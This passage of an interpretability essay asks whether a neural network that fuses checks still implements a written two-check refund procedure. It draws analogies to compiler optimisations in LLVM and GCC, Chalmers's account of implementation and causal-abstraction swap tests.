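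Some rewrites go further and remove one or both of the programmer's limits. *InstCombineAndOrXor.cpp*, a source file in the LLVM compiler, contains the rule for fixed limits. If the lower limit is the smallest value that x can have, the compiler drops the lower test because every value of x passes it. Jelinek (2017), in *[PATCH] Implement one optimization from build_range_check in match.pd (PR tree-optimization/81346)*, describes a rewrite in GCC, another compiler, for the range from 1 to 127 in an 8-bit number. GCC reads the number as signed, so that 128 to 255 become negative, and tests whether it is greater than 0, which uses neither 1 nor 127.

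A compiled program still counts as the program the programmer wrote, even if the compiler has changed its structure. According to *General principles*, a chapter of the standard for the C++ programming language, a compiler only has to preserve the program's observable behaviour, such as the data it writes to files. Programmers call this the "as-if" rule. By this rule, the verdict network implements the refund procedure, because it grants and refuses refunds as if it had made both checks.

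One objection is that a compiler has to preserve behaviour on every input, while researchers test a trained network on samples. goldstein.w.n (2023), in *[DAGCombiner] Fold unsigned and/or of comparisons checking boundaries*, for example, proposed applying the single comparison in more cases, but only where LLVM can prove that the limits are in the right order. Suppose someone enters 850 as the lower limit and 350 as the upper one. No price can pass both tests, but 350 − 850 wraps around to more than 4 billion, so without that requirement the single comparison would accept a price of 900. The proposal came with proofs and an exhaustive test.

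A reviewer of a related rewrite was just as strict. Zheng (2025), in *[llvm] [InstCombine] Fold icmp with clamp into unsigned bound check (PR #161303)*, noticed that the proof assumed a condition the code didn't check. The condition fails only when the range covers every possible value. Zheng called this "unlikely to happen in practice" but still asked for a guard. (The C++ standard does make an exception for inputs that cause a program to perform an undefined operation, and requires nothing of the program on those inputs.) Alpaca, by comparison, answered 85% of the price questions correctly.

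This objection is about evidence, though, and merging is only part of the problem. The verdict network from the first section gives the correct verdict for every possible purchase, like a correctly compiled program. Even if a trained network had two separate checks, researchers would still have tested it only on samples.

A network that computes the checks separately can be tested with fewer samples. Suppose a procedure has ten checks, each of which reads its own field with 100 possible values, so there are 10²⁰ possible inputs. If we know that the network computes each check from its own field and then combines the ten results, 1,000 tests cover the checks and another 1,024 cover every combination of results. If one unit fuses all ten, we can't use this shortcut unless we know how the unit works.

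### One counterpart for each check

The demand for separate parts comes from a debate about whether "implements" means anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. If any mapping from physical states to machine states is allowed, even a rock implements every such machine. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers rejects Putnam's argument but agrees that it shows we need a better account of implementation.

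In Chalmers's account, the state of a computation is a list of components instead of a single label. To implement the computation, a physical system must divide into parts that correspond to the components, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. We can write the refund rule both ways:

- With a single label, the machine has four states, one for each combination of A and B, and only the state for (1,1) leads to a refund. The pair unit implements this machine.
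- With a list, the state has one component for A and one for B. The pair unit no longer qualifies as it stands, because one unit can't supply two parts.

The network with separate units implements both machines, but the verdict unit implements neither because it has the same value in three of the four states.

The parts must also be meaningfully distinct, or two copies of one quantity could count as two checks. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* proposes information-based criteria for when the parts of a state are independent.

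Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between behaviour and method. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same steps. The pair, count and verdict networks are weakly equivalent to the written refund rule. For people, response times are one kind of evidence about steps. For example, a clerk who stops at the first failed check should finish sooner with old items. The toy refund networks do the same amount of arithmetic for every purchase, so evidence about their steps has to come from swap tests instead of timing.

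The best argument for requiring separate parts is that someone reading a written procedure can predict what would happen if one check alone came out differently. An unopened item bought 40 days ago would get a refund if it passed the date check. The verdict network has no date result to change, so someone who hears that it follows the two-check procedure will wrongly expect it to have one.

Some procedures keep two checks separate so that one can catch mistakes the other misses. Suppose two employees must independently approve every refund over 500 dollars, and each wrongly approves one bad claim in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both approve only one bad claim in 100. A network that judges as well as one employee, but makes a single judgement and enters it on both lines of the form, would approve bad claims ten times as often, though the completed forms would look the same.

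Many documents list steps only to help the reader. A shop might put up a poster that reads "We refund unopened items for 30 days", which lists no steps. Its manual for clerks divides the same rule into two checks, and its guide for trainees might divide the date check into finding the receipt, reading the date and counting the days. All three texts lead to the same refunds. If every listed step needed its own counterpart in the network, the verdict network would implement the poster but not the manual, and the shop could change what the network implements just by editing the manual.

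We can use Chalmers's account to determine whether a system implements a given automaton, but we first have to decide which automaton the manual describes. The number of bullet points is a poor guide to whether the manual requires separate checks. Better evidence would be a requirement to give the reason for each refusal, to make the checks in a fixed order, or to have two people decide independently.

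The C++ standard lets programmers mark a variable as "volatile", which requires the compiler to carry out every access to it strictly as the language's rules describe. The compiler can still merge other steps. Few written procedures mark which steps must stay separate, so we usually have to infer this from the procedure's purpose.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by separating implementation from explanation. They accept a definition of implementation that allows any translation of the network, so it covers the circuit M* and almost any algorithm for the task. They reason that even a strange translation lets someone control the network, at least in principle.

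Even under this definition, the verdict network implements the verdict model but not the fine model. Whether it implements the written procedure depends on which model we take the procedure to describe.

But a true claim of implementation may explain very little. Geiger and colleagues don't see what more we could ask for if we wanted to understand one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one system at one moment. They say we are almost never in that position, because we observe only a small part of a system's behaviour, we want to predict what it will do after further training, and the task is often open-ended.

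They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the general algorithm, which judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. The child only has to recognise whether two arrows point the same way. If the child fails, the inner state we took to mean "same" meant, at best, "same" within a limited domain. An explanation that holds only for shapes and faces would have fitted all the earlier tests.

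Likewise, to predict what a network will do with new inputs, we need parts that the network uses to process them. A translation we built to fit the old inputs may not pick out those parts. This explains why the state of the two boundary checks in Llama still helped predict its answers when the currency changed, while a probe trained on the original wording did much worse.

Programmers already choose whether a compiler may merge steps or must keep them separate, depending on what they are doing. According to GCC's *Optimization Levels*, when a program is compiled without optimization, a programmer can stop it between two statements, give any variable a new value, and get exactly the results that the source code implies. In causal abstraction terms, this is a guarantee about the results of interventions on the program's variables.

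Optimised programs don't have that guarantee. According to GCC's *Debugging Options*, "some variables you declared may not exist at all". IBM's compiler guide, *Debugging optimized code*, suggests debugging an unoptimised version first, then recompiling it with the desired optimisations. Both versions implement the source program, but only the unoptimised one is reliable for testing what would happen if an intermediate result were different.

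### Tracing an error

The verdict alone isn't enough to explain a refusal or trace an error. Suppose a network refunds an unopened item that the customer bought 35 days ago. In the network with separate units, we can look at the unit for A. If it holds 1, the date check went wrong, and if it holds 0, the date check was right and the output unit combined the results incorrectly. We can't tell which step went wrong from a verdict unit that holds 1, because nothing records the date result separately.

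Even with separate units, calling the 1 a mistake assumes that the unit is supposed to apply the 30-day limit. We could instead describe the unit as correctly applying a different check, "at most 30 days, or exactly 35". Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, the network implements an algorithm that includes this exception. But on that description the network never misrepresents anything, and on many accounts a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it.

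They suggest two reasons to prefer the ordinary algorithm anyway. It is simpler, so it may be a better basis for prediction. A larger system may also treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. With refunds, we have a more direct reason. The shop wrote down the limit, so the documented check gives us a standard for A that doesn't depend on what the network does.

### When 30 days becomes 14

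Suppose the shop shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14. In the network with separate units, we change only the limit that the unit for A applies. The network now rejects unopened items bought 15 to 30 days ago, and no other decision changes.

For a verdict unit, the size of the change depends on how the unit computes its verdict. It might use the score from the earlier section, (30−days)/10 + 4·B, and pass an item that scores at least 4. Raising that cutoff to 5.6 gives a 14-day limit, so changing one number is enough here too. If the unit instead stores a separate answer for every combination of days and seal, 16 answers have to change. The table also shows the change needed if the shop extends the period to 60 days. The figures are calculated for toy networks that count whole days, not measured in trained networks.

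| How the network decides | From 30 to 14 days | From 30 to 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | change the limit in A to 14 | change the limit in A to 60 |
| Verdict from a score | raise the cutoff from 4 to 5.6 | no cutoff works, but raising the seal's points from 4 to 7 does |
| Verdict from stored answers | change 16 answers | change 30 answers |

No cutoff on the score gives a 60-day limit, because an unopened item scores only 1 on day 60, while an opened item scores 3 on the day of purchase. Any cutoff low enough to accept the unopened item also accepts the opened one. Changing one number, the points for the seal, can fix this, but someone following the manual and looking for the date check would have no reason to change it.

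Whether the shop shortens or lengthens the period also matters. The shop can shorten it from 30 days to 14 without changing the verdict network, by overwriting its verdict with 0 for every item bought 15 to 30 days ago. This always works because an item that fails the date check gets no refund, whatever the state of its seal.

Extending the period is harder. For an item bought 45 days ago, the verdict is 0 whether or not the seal is intact, so we can't tell from the unit which of these items should now get a refund. In the network with separate units, we overwrite A with 1 for these items, and the output unit still depends on the seal. Adding 1 to the count unit's value would also work, because we know these items failed the old date check.

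In a trained network, the date check may involve thousands of weights, and changing it usually means training on new examples. If the network has a separate site for A, we can train only the part that computes A and freeze the rest. If the verdict is fused, training to change the date check can disturb how the network treats the seal, so the examples must also cover opened items. Even with a separate site for A, the change is local only if the network has no second copy of the date check and uses the site for nothing else. A high IIA for the refund decision doesn't establish either condition.

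This problem rarely arises in compiled programs. The fused price test, x − 350 ≤ 500, still contains both limits, because the lower one is 350 and the upper one is 350 + 500. Popov (2021), in *[llvm] 58ebc79*, has LLVM turn such tests back into ordinary ranges to combine them with other comparisons. Raising the upper bound to 9.00 dollars would change the 500 to 550. Raising the lower bound to 4.00 dollars instead would change both numbers, to 400 and 450. Programmers don't have to work this out, because they can edit the limit in the source code and recompile.

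Merging checks is harmless in a compiled program partly because the separate checks still exist in the source code, which can be edited and recompiled. Editing the shop's manual changes nothing in a trained network. The network's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, and retraining takes the place of recompiling.

### Reporting the finest grouping that passes

Researchers could avoid arguing about the word "implements" by reporting the finest grouping of the documented checks that passes their tests. Suppose the shop also requires a receipt (check D), and the finest passing grouping is {A,B},{D}. The shop then knows that it can probably drop the receipt requirement with one local change, but extending the refund period may require retraining. This is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether the network implements the procedure. The finest grouping also covers the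 coarser ones, because if a grouping passes exactly, so does every grouping made by merging its parts.

But there may be no single finest grouping. Suppose a network first stores A and B together in a pair unit and D in another unit. In the next layer, one unit copies A from the pair and another holds B∧D, and the output unit grants a refund when both hold 1. The first layer passes the test for {A,B},{D}, and the second passes the test for {A},{B,D}. Neither grouping is finer than the other, and the network has no alignment with all three checks separate unless we translate the pair unit, for example into two binary digits. The report therefore has to name the layers and translations that the researchers allowed.

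The reported grouping will also be too fine if the test pairs are too easy, as when a verdict site passes for A with a score of 91%. It will be too coarse if the search missed a separate check. A result of {A,B},{D} doesn't establish whether the network stores A and B as a pair, a count or a verdict.

As a general rule for such reports, Lin and Liu propose that researchers state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. One assumption they list is that a swap doesn't activate a parallel route that stays dormant on ordinary runs. They describe an experiment in which changing a network's state along the expected direction had the expected effect, but so did activating a second direction at right angles to it. The successful swap therefore didn't show which direction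 the network normally uses.

For the refund network, a report that follows this rule might state that a linear map isolated D in one layer, that no search in the tested layers separated A from B, and that all swaps used discriminating pairs of purchases up to 60 days old. It would also warn that if the swaps of D worked only through a dormant route, the evidence would no longer support a separate D, and the grouping would revert to {A,B,D}.

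Such a report means that, for these purchases and these maps, changing only the receipt result affects the decision as the procedure implies. A and B may still be separable. A shop that only wants correct decisions doesn't need the grouping, but one that plans to extend its refund period needs a grouping that keeps A separate, which {A,B},{D} doesn't do.
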